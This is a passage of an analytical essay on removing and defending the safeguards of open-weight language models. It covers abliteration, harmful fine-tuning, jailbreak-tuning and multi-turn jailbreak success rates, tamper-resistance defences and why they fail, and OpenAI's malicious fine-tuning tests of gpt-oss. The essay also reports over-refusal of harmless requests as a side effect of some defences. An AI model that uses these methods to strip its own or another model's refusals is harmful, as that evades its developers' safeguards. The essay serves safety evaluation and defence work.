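Kuo and colleagues then proposed their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It resembles TAR, except that the simulated attack is abliteration. At each step, the program abliterates a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy produces harmful text, and adjusts the original so that abliterated copies will do so less readily.

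On the small Gemma 3 model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to a model that already had SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to one with TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. On its own, ART also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

A further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B compared abliteration with fine-tuning. ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. TAR lowered fine-tuning's success rate to about 50%. With both defences, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. That 67% is much higher than the 26% for TAR alone in the earlier table, which covers the same model and requests, so the two experiments evidently differed in set-up and their figures aren't comparable.

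The same experiment included three other defences. One of them, Vaccine, is related to latent adversarial training because it makes a model less sensitive to disturbances in its internal processing. All three made fine-tuning somewhat less successful but left the model vulnerable to abliteration.

### Why the same failure recurs

Circuit breaking stopped most text attacks but failed when someone fine-tuned the model. TAR resisted many kinds of fine-tuning, but abliteration got past it fairly often. ART made abliteration harder but left fine-tuning as easy as before. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 models and defended variants against nine attacks and found that current defences of this kind mostly failed.

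Part of the reason is that the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate before the release, while the attacker can study the finished weights and then choose a different one. Training rewards the model only for surviving the simulated attacks, and the model may learn to do so in a narrow way, as happened with TAR, which produced enormous errors for a few steps. Testing has the same weakness. Researchers tend to test a defence against the kind of attack they designed it to resist, so their results look good until someone tries another kind.

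The hazardous knowledge is also still in the model. Each defence blocks some of the routes to it, and the attacker needs only one open route. Kuo and colleagues conclude that truly robust protection will have to eliminate the knowledge, as data filtering attempts to do.

I would put the conclusion a little less strongly.

*Guardrails Under Test* raises another possibility, building refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the abilities that make the model useful. SEAM attempts something similar for fine-tuning. The article adds that no open-weight developer has convincingly demonstrated a solution in public.

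### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that a breakable safeguard can still be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They don't try to stop someone with a large fraction of the computing power used for the original training, because that person could train a model without safeguards anyway. On this view, a defence succeeds if removing it takes enough computing power to deter most people who would otherwise try.

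This standard is reasonable, but it matters much less when attackers don't each have to do the work themselves. As with data filtering, one person can upload an altered copy for everyone else, and the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face suggest that many people are willing to do so. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser, so its users don't need to download anything. The company says its service helps security teams imitate attackers.

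Making refusals harder to remove could still give defenders time. If removing them from a new model took a skilled team three months, hosting companies and other defenders would have that long to prepare. The delay now seems much shorter. Weidmann claims 90 minutes for Gemma 4, and *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have stripped refusals from large open-weight models within days of release. The same article notes that removal gets harder as models grow, though someone has already done it to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

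### Putting refusals back

Downstream users can also alter a model to make it safer. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, a November LessWrong post, Skye and Eam (2026) started with an abliterated version of Gemma 4 12B and asked GPT-6.1 Sol to restore Gemma's refusals without making it less useful.

GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 12 hours with one GPU. It wrote example conversations, fine-tuned the abliterated Gemma on them, checked the result on 338 test questions and tried again with revised examples. Each attempt started from the same abliterated model, so improvements had to come from better examples rather than longer training. It finally chose a version trained on 1,098 distinct conversations. In one of them, a user wants to tell a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it, and the assistant declines but offers to write an honest update.

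Skye and Eam set aside another 337 questions until GPT-6.1 Sol had made its choice. A third model graded each answer three times, so the totals below are larger than the number of questions.

| Judgements on the held-out questions | Google's release | Abliterated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Refused a harmless request | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

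The retrained model gave less help with harmful requests than Google's own release, but it refused harmless requests about three times as often. Skye and Eam had set a limit in advance of five percentage points above the abliterated model's refusal rate on harmless requests. The retrained model stayed within that limit on the questions available for training but exceeded it on the held-out ones.

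The experiment is small and the results are self-reported. The held-out questions came from the same two published collections as the practice questions, so the results don't show how the model would handle very different requests. The researchers left out biological and medical questions and report no tests with jailbreaks. The grader, GPT-6 Luna, is another OpenAI model and may apply some of the same standards for a good refusal as GPT-6.1 Sol.

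Even so, a fall from 71% to under 1% is too large for these problems to explain entirely. A business that wants to use an altered model, or one whose refusals have weakened during fine-tuning, can probably restore the refusals in a day at modest cost. The business would be wise to test the new refusals on its own customers' questions. The retraining protects only the copies the business runs. It was ordinary fine-tuning with no special resistance to tampering, so anyone who obtained those weights could presumably abliterate them again.

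## Measuring safety when the model can be altered

Developers usually test the version of a model they are about to release. People can then turn an open-weight model into hundreds of other versions, and the released one is probably among the least dangerous.

Testing only the released version can also hide differences between models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much five Llama 3 models could help with biological weapons. As released, most had similarly low scores whatever their size, because the larger models knew more but refused to share it. Once the researchers removed the refusals, the larger models scored higher. A government that saw only the released versions' scores might conclude that publishing the largest model was no riskier than publishing the smallest.

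### The worst-case score

To allow for alterations, a tester can make several altered copies of a model, score each one and report the highest result. The worst-case score is the highest harmful capability found over a set of alterations within a stated budget:

worst-case score = highest *H*(altered model) among the tested alterations that cost no more than *B*

*H* measures harmful capability. *B* is the budget, which might be 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, $500 of computing power or a month of a specialist's time. The set also includes the unaltered model, since leaving it unchanged uses none of the budget.

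This score is a lower bound on the worst case, the most harmful capability anyone could get out of the model on the same budget. A tester tries perhaps a few hundred alterations, and an untried one may work better. Adding another attack can raise the highest score but can't lower it. A high score is therefore good evidence that someone can make the model dangerous, while a low score may only mean that the tester missed the right attack.

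The bound assumes that *H* is accurate. Every measured score includes some luck, and the highest of 40 scores is likely to have been raised by it. The tester can correct for this by using one set of questions to choose the strongest attack and reporting that attack's score on another set.

Some alterations remove a model's refusals but also badly damage its abilities. *TamperBench* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solely to maximize its harm score, and the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic test, fell from 59% to 18%. A model that has lost that much knowledge will probably give faulty instructions for making a weapon, even if it doesn't refuse.

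Testers should report ruined models separately instead of discarding them, because a ruined model may still be useful for some purposes. One that has lost its knowledge of chemistry could still write a thousand abusive messages.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer filters its training data, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and releases it with a cautious system message. A tester puts 100 questions about a hazardous field to five versions of the model, and a specialist counts the answers that are correct and usable. Each row includes the alterations from the rows above it.

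| Version | Agreed to answer | Correct, usable answers | Ordinary science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 8 | 4 | 80% |
| System message deleted | 22 | 11 | 80% |
| Refusals removed | 94 | 46 | 79% |
| Trained on papers from the hazardous field | 96 | 58 | 77% |
| Trained much longer on the same papers | 100 | 9 | 31% |

Deleting the system message adds 7 usable answers, which measures the protection the message provided. Removing the refusals adds another 35, which measures the protection from refusal training. The safety gap is the sum, 42 answers.

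Training on the hazardous papers adds another 12 answers, which shows how much missing knowledge an attacker could put back. The data filter may be why the knowledge was missing, but the model might have lacked it anyway. To isolate the filter's effect, the developer would need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If that model gave 61 usable answers after its refusals were removed, the filter would have kept out 15 answers (61 minus 46), and the attacker's training would have recovered most of them.

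If the tester allows the science score to fall by at most a tenth, the worst-case score is 58. The tester reports the last version on a separate line. That version would have ranked as the most dangerous of the five under a grader that counted agreement instead of usable answers.

The order of the alterations affects the difference measured for each one, but not the total. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2's system message had a large effect once the refusals were removed, so a tester who removed the refusals first and then deleted the message might credit more of the 42 answers to deleting the message.

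### Testing with prompts alone

The tests that need the fewest resources leave the weights alone and vary only the prompts. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models this way in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. They also ran conversations, typically of 5 to 10 turns, in which an attacking model adapted each message to the previous answer. These conversations covered 96 harmful aims and used five strategies, such as starting with innocent questions and gradually escalating.

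| Model | Attack success rate, single prompt | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Conversations worked better than single prompts against every model. The report describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, although its figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. Part of the increase probably comes from the extra tries a conversation allows. The single prompts also came from a different collection than the 96 aims, so the two columns cover different requests.

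Chang and colleagues work for Cisco, which sells the testing product they used, and their report recommends that organisations consider buying protection of this kind. The rates may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them because the single prompts came from Cisco's private database. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both conducted the conversations and judged whether they had succeeded. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all models, or about 62 per model. That is hard to reconcile with their rate of 94.78% for a single strategy against Mistral, which would need at least 115 conversations.

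The report attributes Gemma's low conversation rate to Google's emphasis on safety. But Gemma is also by far the smallest model in the table, and with one billion parameters it may lose track of a long conversation. The safety explanation is also less convincing because Gemma's single-prompt rate is higher than those of four larger models.

These rates are useful to a business that plans to host one of the models unchanged. The tests left the refusal training intact, so they show little about what someone with the weights could do.

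### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues built a set of free programs that remove a model's safeguards and test the model before and after. One program fine-tunes the model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers, and another abliterates it. A third fine-tunes it on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples, to imitate a business that accidentally weakens the model's refusals.

The best test would put realistic dangerous questions to the model and have experts check the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They multiplied two simpler measurements instead:

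effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with them

For biology, the compliance rate is the share of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons that the model answers instead of refusing. A language model wrote the questions, and an automated grader judges the replies. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues had to clean for their filtering experiments. Its questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To keep any refusals from affecting the score, the toolkit ignores the model's written answer and uses whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability.

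Dombrowski and colleagues found that the released Llama 3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. With safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. At 95% compliance, those accuracies give effective dangerous capabilities of 0.52 and 0.81, compared with less than 0.05 for most of the released models, so the gap between released and altered models widens with size. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

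The two ways of removing safeguards had different side effects. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration had almost no effect on quality. A tester who used only fine-tuning might conclude that removing safeguards always damages a model. (The researchers couldn't abliterate the largest Llama on their hardware, so its results come from fine-tuning a compressed copy.)

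A small safety gap can mean that the safeguards are hard to remove or that they barely worked in the first place. As released, Llama 3.3 70B complied with dangerous requests more often than the other Llama models did. That makes its gap smaller without making the model any safer once its safeguards are removed. Reports should therefore give the scores from before and after removal as well as the difference.

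Multiplying the two measurements assumes that a model answers dangerous questions about as accurately as harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that the product will be too high if this is false. They also tested only ordinary refusal training, so their results don't cover models trained to resist tampering.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* searches harder for the strongest attack. Its main experiment covered 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences, including circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR.

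The researchers ran nine attacks on each model. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, and six fine-tune it on harmful examples, which one attack translates into French. Three of the six are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to every training example so that the model learns to comply when the jailbreak is present. The ninth is Schwinn's attack, which alters the numbers that represent the model's input and had already defeated circuit breaking.

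How well fine-tuning works depends heavily on its settings, such as the size and number of training steps. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with up to 1,024 steps. A search program used the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones, including the chat template.

They scored harm with StrongREJECT, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They then excluded every trial in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than a tenth, for example from 50% to 44%, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

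All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective, averaging 0.81 to 0.82.

Llama 3 8B with TAR had the best result among the defended models, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended version's 0.88. However, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from formatting, because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter. A more lenient grader raised the score to 24%. The usefulness limit doesn't penalise this loss because it compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack, so readers also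 need to look at the starting scores.

Another defended version, CRL, builds on circuit breaking. It lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst-case score was 0.87, almost the same as with no defence. CRL might help a developer worried about careless customers, but not one worried about determined attackers.

Differences between the undefended models were small. The chat version of Qwen3-4B had a worst-case score of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for its base model. In the Llama family, the chat versions were usually slightly less safe than the base models, apparently because they were better at writing the harmful answers. Very small models had lower scores, but mostly because they were less capable. They refused about as often as larger models and gave vaguer, less convincing answers.

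The researchers also ran a few attacks on larger models. After the same kind of fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. Larger models seem no harder to alter, which fits the widening gap that Dombrowski and colleagues found.

### How these scores go wrong

**Weak attack tuning.** A researcher who has invented a defence has little reason to spend weeks looking for attack settings that break it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more, whereas outside tests find that defences withstand only several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look, but outsiders still tend to find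 the defences weaker.

*TamperBench* has this problem too. The researchers didn't tune the attack on the model's input numbers, because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. That attack had relatively little effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, perhaps because it wasn't tuned. The nine attacks also don't include abliteration, which often succeeded in Kuo and colleagues' tests of defended models.

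StrongREJECT is better than a grader that only looks for refusals because it scores vague answers lower than detailed ones. But it rates how convincing an answer is, and a confident, detailed answer can still be wrong, which is why the ruined Qwen model could get a high harm score. Scores also depend on which version of StrongREJECT is used. A second version, which uses a small model that researchers can run themselves, gave the attacked Llama 3 8B an average of 0.76 instead of 0.85.

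**Proxy questions that a model can guess.** A model that knew no biology could still score 25% on WMDP-Bio by guessing at random, or 46% by always picking the longest option. If it complied with 95% of requests, the Safety Gap Toolkit would give it an effective dangerous capability of 0.24 or 0.44. A simple correction for random guessing is:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%

This lowers the smallest Llama's score from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%. The largest model then scores twice as high as the smallest, instead of about one and a half times as high. Guessing therefore makes small models look more dangerous than they are, and correcting for it strengthens the finding that the gap grows with size. The correction doesn't deal with the longest-option trick, and fixing that requires cleaned questions.

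An attack budget set too low can make a defence look more effective than it is. *TamperBench* tested this with a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack cut the attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82 against every setting of the two defences tested.

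The weaker budget makes sense for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and can limit its customers' training, but it makes little sense for downloaded weights, since even thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars, as *Open Technical Problems* notes.

### Government evaluations

Two government institutes regularly test open-weight models, mainly to find out how capable they are. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud processors with the system message and settings that DeepSeek recommends. It reported results on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reported no tests of refusals or of versions with altered weights.

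CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private, but the estimate is for the model as released. An earlier CAISI evaluation had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in both security and performance. In November 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

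In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

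On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated network it matched those released about seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI reports no changes to the weights of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task but complied after the testers retried a few times, so removing the refusals would have added little to these scores.

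Training the models on hacking tasks might have added more. AISI says its results "likely slightly" underestimate what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The results are surely underestimates, but "slightly" is a guess because AISI didn't measure the size of the effect.

AISI gave each run on the simulated network up to 100 million tokens, far more than most tests of language models allow. At the developers' advertised prices, a run using all of them would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many attackers could afford hundreds of these runs, so ten runs is a modest budget.

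CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It rates the model's hacking ability as on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months earlier, and describes GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, after the testers gave it initial access to the network.

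One success in ten attempts is a low average, but a worst-case score should count it because an attacker can keep trying. The true rate could be far from 10%, since the estimate is based on a single success.

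## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two models as dangerous as it could. Its researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and hacking, and tested the modified model. They call this malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues describe it in a paper OpenAI posted on release day and say the results contributed to the decision to release the models.

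### What OpenAI wanted to know

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability. The company defines this level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking severe risks. In biology, a High model can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat, beyond the help they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

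The unaltered model was below High in all three areas the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI did the malicious fine-tuning only for the first two because it thought the model was too far from High in self-improvement for some extra training to matter.

Biology was the most pressing risk. Less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published a safety report that treated ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI could filter and monitor how people used ChatGPT Agent, but it could not do this for gpt-oss once the weights were public.

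### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because someone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which the imagined attacker could roughly afford. Since the price of the training run alone doesn't separate these two kinds of attacker, the imagined one must lack the data, the know-how and the money for all the experiments that precede a successful run.

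This attacker is far more capable than the ones assumed in most of the tests described in the previous section, but OpenAI did not cover every kind of attack. METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights and skip most of the work. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope.

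### Two ways of altering the model

OpenAI made both alterations with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the better attempts, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. The researchers used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models and ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning level.

To remove refusals, OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and OpenAI found that the model could maintain its performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

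The researchers then trained the model in a particular field. For biology, it practised on published and private question sets, using a web browser. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. It had a command line with standard security tools and a browser that blocked websites containing the solutions.

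OpenAI didn't release the altered weights, and it described the training only in outline so as not to help real attackers.

### Biology results

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking a closed model. In the table, a "strong expert" is one at the 80th percentile of the experts tested.

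| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
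| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher baseline | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The comparisons with other models come from the paper, which tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. The model card reports scores for the released version, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable. This may be why o3 ranks first on the multiple-choice test in the model card, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss is one point ahead in the paper. The paper also describes the 54% baseline as a strong expert's score, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus.

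SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped OpenAI run four further tests covering knowledge of particular pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual red-teaming, and judged that the model was less reliable overall than o3 and had less depth.

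Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. On the long written questions, for example, the released model always refused and so scored about 0%, while the altered model beat the experts. An attacker may therefore not need millions of dollars to get most of the benefit. People already remove refusals from open-weight models cheaply, and gpt-oss comes with basic support for a browsing tool.

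The researchers had the model answer each multiple-choice question several times and took the most common answer, but the scores stayed about the same.

### Why OpenAI judged the model to be below High

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. For biology, this conclusion depends heavily on the protocol tests. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short on ProtocolQA and on the new TroubleshootingBench, for which 12 scientists with PhDs provided the human scores.

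These tests are relevant because experiments often fail, and a novice who can't work out why will get stuck. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss can't read images, which limits its usefulness in a laboratory. But the High threshold covers help for novices, and a model could help a novice a great deal without troubleshooting as well as a scientist. None of the tests measured how much a novice could achieve with the model. Measuring that directly would be slow and possibly dangerous, so the tests are reasonable substitutes, but a score below an expert's doesn't establish that the model is below High.

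Outsiders also can't check what thresholds OpenAI used. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement based on test results, likely attackers, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain why it chose them.

### Hacking results

Fine-tuning added little here. On the professional-level challenges, the model card reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, where a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. The paper reports a slight improvement over the original gpt-oss, but within the margin of error.

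OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. No model solved any of them unaided. The model card says hints didn't help either, but the paper implies that some models succeeded with hints.

Removing refusals and adding web browsing, the two methods that worked in biology, did little to help in the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so it wasn't surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises didn't fix these weaknesses.

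The researchers tried three other methods, including having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and none added more than four points. They also estimated what persistence could achieve, using the usual formula for repeated attempts with an added term, α:

share of challenges solved within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that later attempts tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones, so each adds less. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges, which extrapolates far beyond the 16 attempts per challenge described in the model card. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts are feasible for someone using their own computers to search public software for weaknesses, but probably too conspicuous for someone trying to stay unnoticed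 on a live system.

### Could a better attacker have done more?

Like any worst-case score, OpenAI's results are lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used simple tools, and other studies have got better results from more elaborate set-ups that divide work among several agents.

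The researchers also didn't train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. They concede that further pretraining on those documents might have increased the model's abilities. For the biology tests, this is probably the most important omission, because reinforcement learning mainly improves how a model uses what it knows or can look up.

OpenAI had advantages that few attackers share, including its own training system and specialist questions written with biosecurity experts. Someone with the assumed budget probably could not have done much better with the same model in August 2025. But attack methods and tools can keep improving, and the weights will still be available.

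### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, to criticise its method before the release. They received a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. They also had an hour to question the researchers.

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. Several of the changes made the tests more demanding or more reliable. OpenAI added the training data on faulty protocols, updated an old virology test and introduced a protocol test whose material wasn't online. It also reran ProtocolQA after fixing a version that had overestimated the models' performance, and reported refusals separately from other failures.

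It declined three urgent recommendations:

- **Use a stronger agent set-up in every test, choosing the best of several attempts.** OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from the rest.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap, since the test gave it information that no other test did.
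- **Measure what an open model adds for someone who also uses closed models.** The reviewers suggested combining answers from both, with refusals scored as zero. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

OpenAI's reason for keeping ProtocolQA is convincing, because dropping it would have removed the main test on which models still trailed experts. Its reply about closed models is less satisfying, because attackers would most want an open model for requests that closed models refuse, and OpenAI in effect admits that its tests contain few of those.

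METR made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of the 17, while METR's table lists 8 as adopted. METR considers five of its urgent requests met and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High, only partly met. METR's figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's totals, because subtracting them leaves five recommendations from the other two reviewers but six urgent ones. Perhaps some recommendations overlapped and the reviewers disagreed about their urgency.

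The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper but says its conclusions stayed the same. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its tests, but not an independent endorsement of the release.

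### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's answer to its second question was that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from open-weight models but would not significantly advance what they could do. The argument can be set out as four premises:

1. Attackers can already download other capable open-weight models, and nobody can withdraw them.
2. On most biology tests, at least one of those models scores at or near the level of gpt-oss.
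3. The tests measure the kinds of help an attacker would need.
4. Nothing else makes gpt-oss much more useful to an attacker than those models.

If all four are true, the release adds little risk, because an attacker without gpt-oss could use another model and do about as well.

The first premise is true. The second doesn't hold on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin even before fine-tuning. This matters because the experts wrote the questions from protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't online for models to memorise. Wallace and colleagues allow for this exception by saying that the release "may contribute a small amount" of new capability.

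The third premise has the same weakness as the judgement about High. Most of the questions are harmless substitutes for steps an attacker would find difficult. The scores probably put models in roughly the right order, but it isn't known how much practical help a gap of a few points represents.

I find the fourth premise the least secure.

Wallace and colleagues considered only test scores, and they acknowledge that models may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, and in how often they invent facts. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single high-end processor, while the much bigger Kimi K2 needs far more hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the cost and difficulty of running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models mostly limit the risk to well-resourced attackers. By that reasoning,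 a much smaller model with similar abilities makes them available to more people. Invented facts might make gpt-oss-120b less useful to an attacker, since without a browser it gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on a test of short factual answers. OpenAI gives no figures for the rival open-weight models on that test, so it is hard to know whether they would mislead an attacker less.

The argument therefore works well for an attacker who can afford to run any of these models, but less well for one who can rent only one processor. It also covers only biology, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's.

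### OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They ran DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking without malicious fine-tuning, and in most cases without a browser. When the models refused, the researchers used jailbreaks, which may have lowered the quality of some answers. They say they lack the capacity to fine-tune every model they compare.

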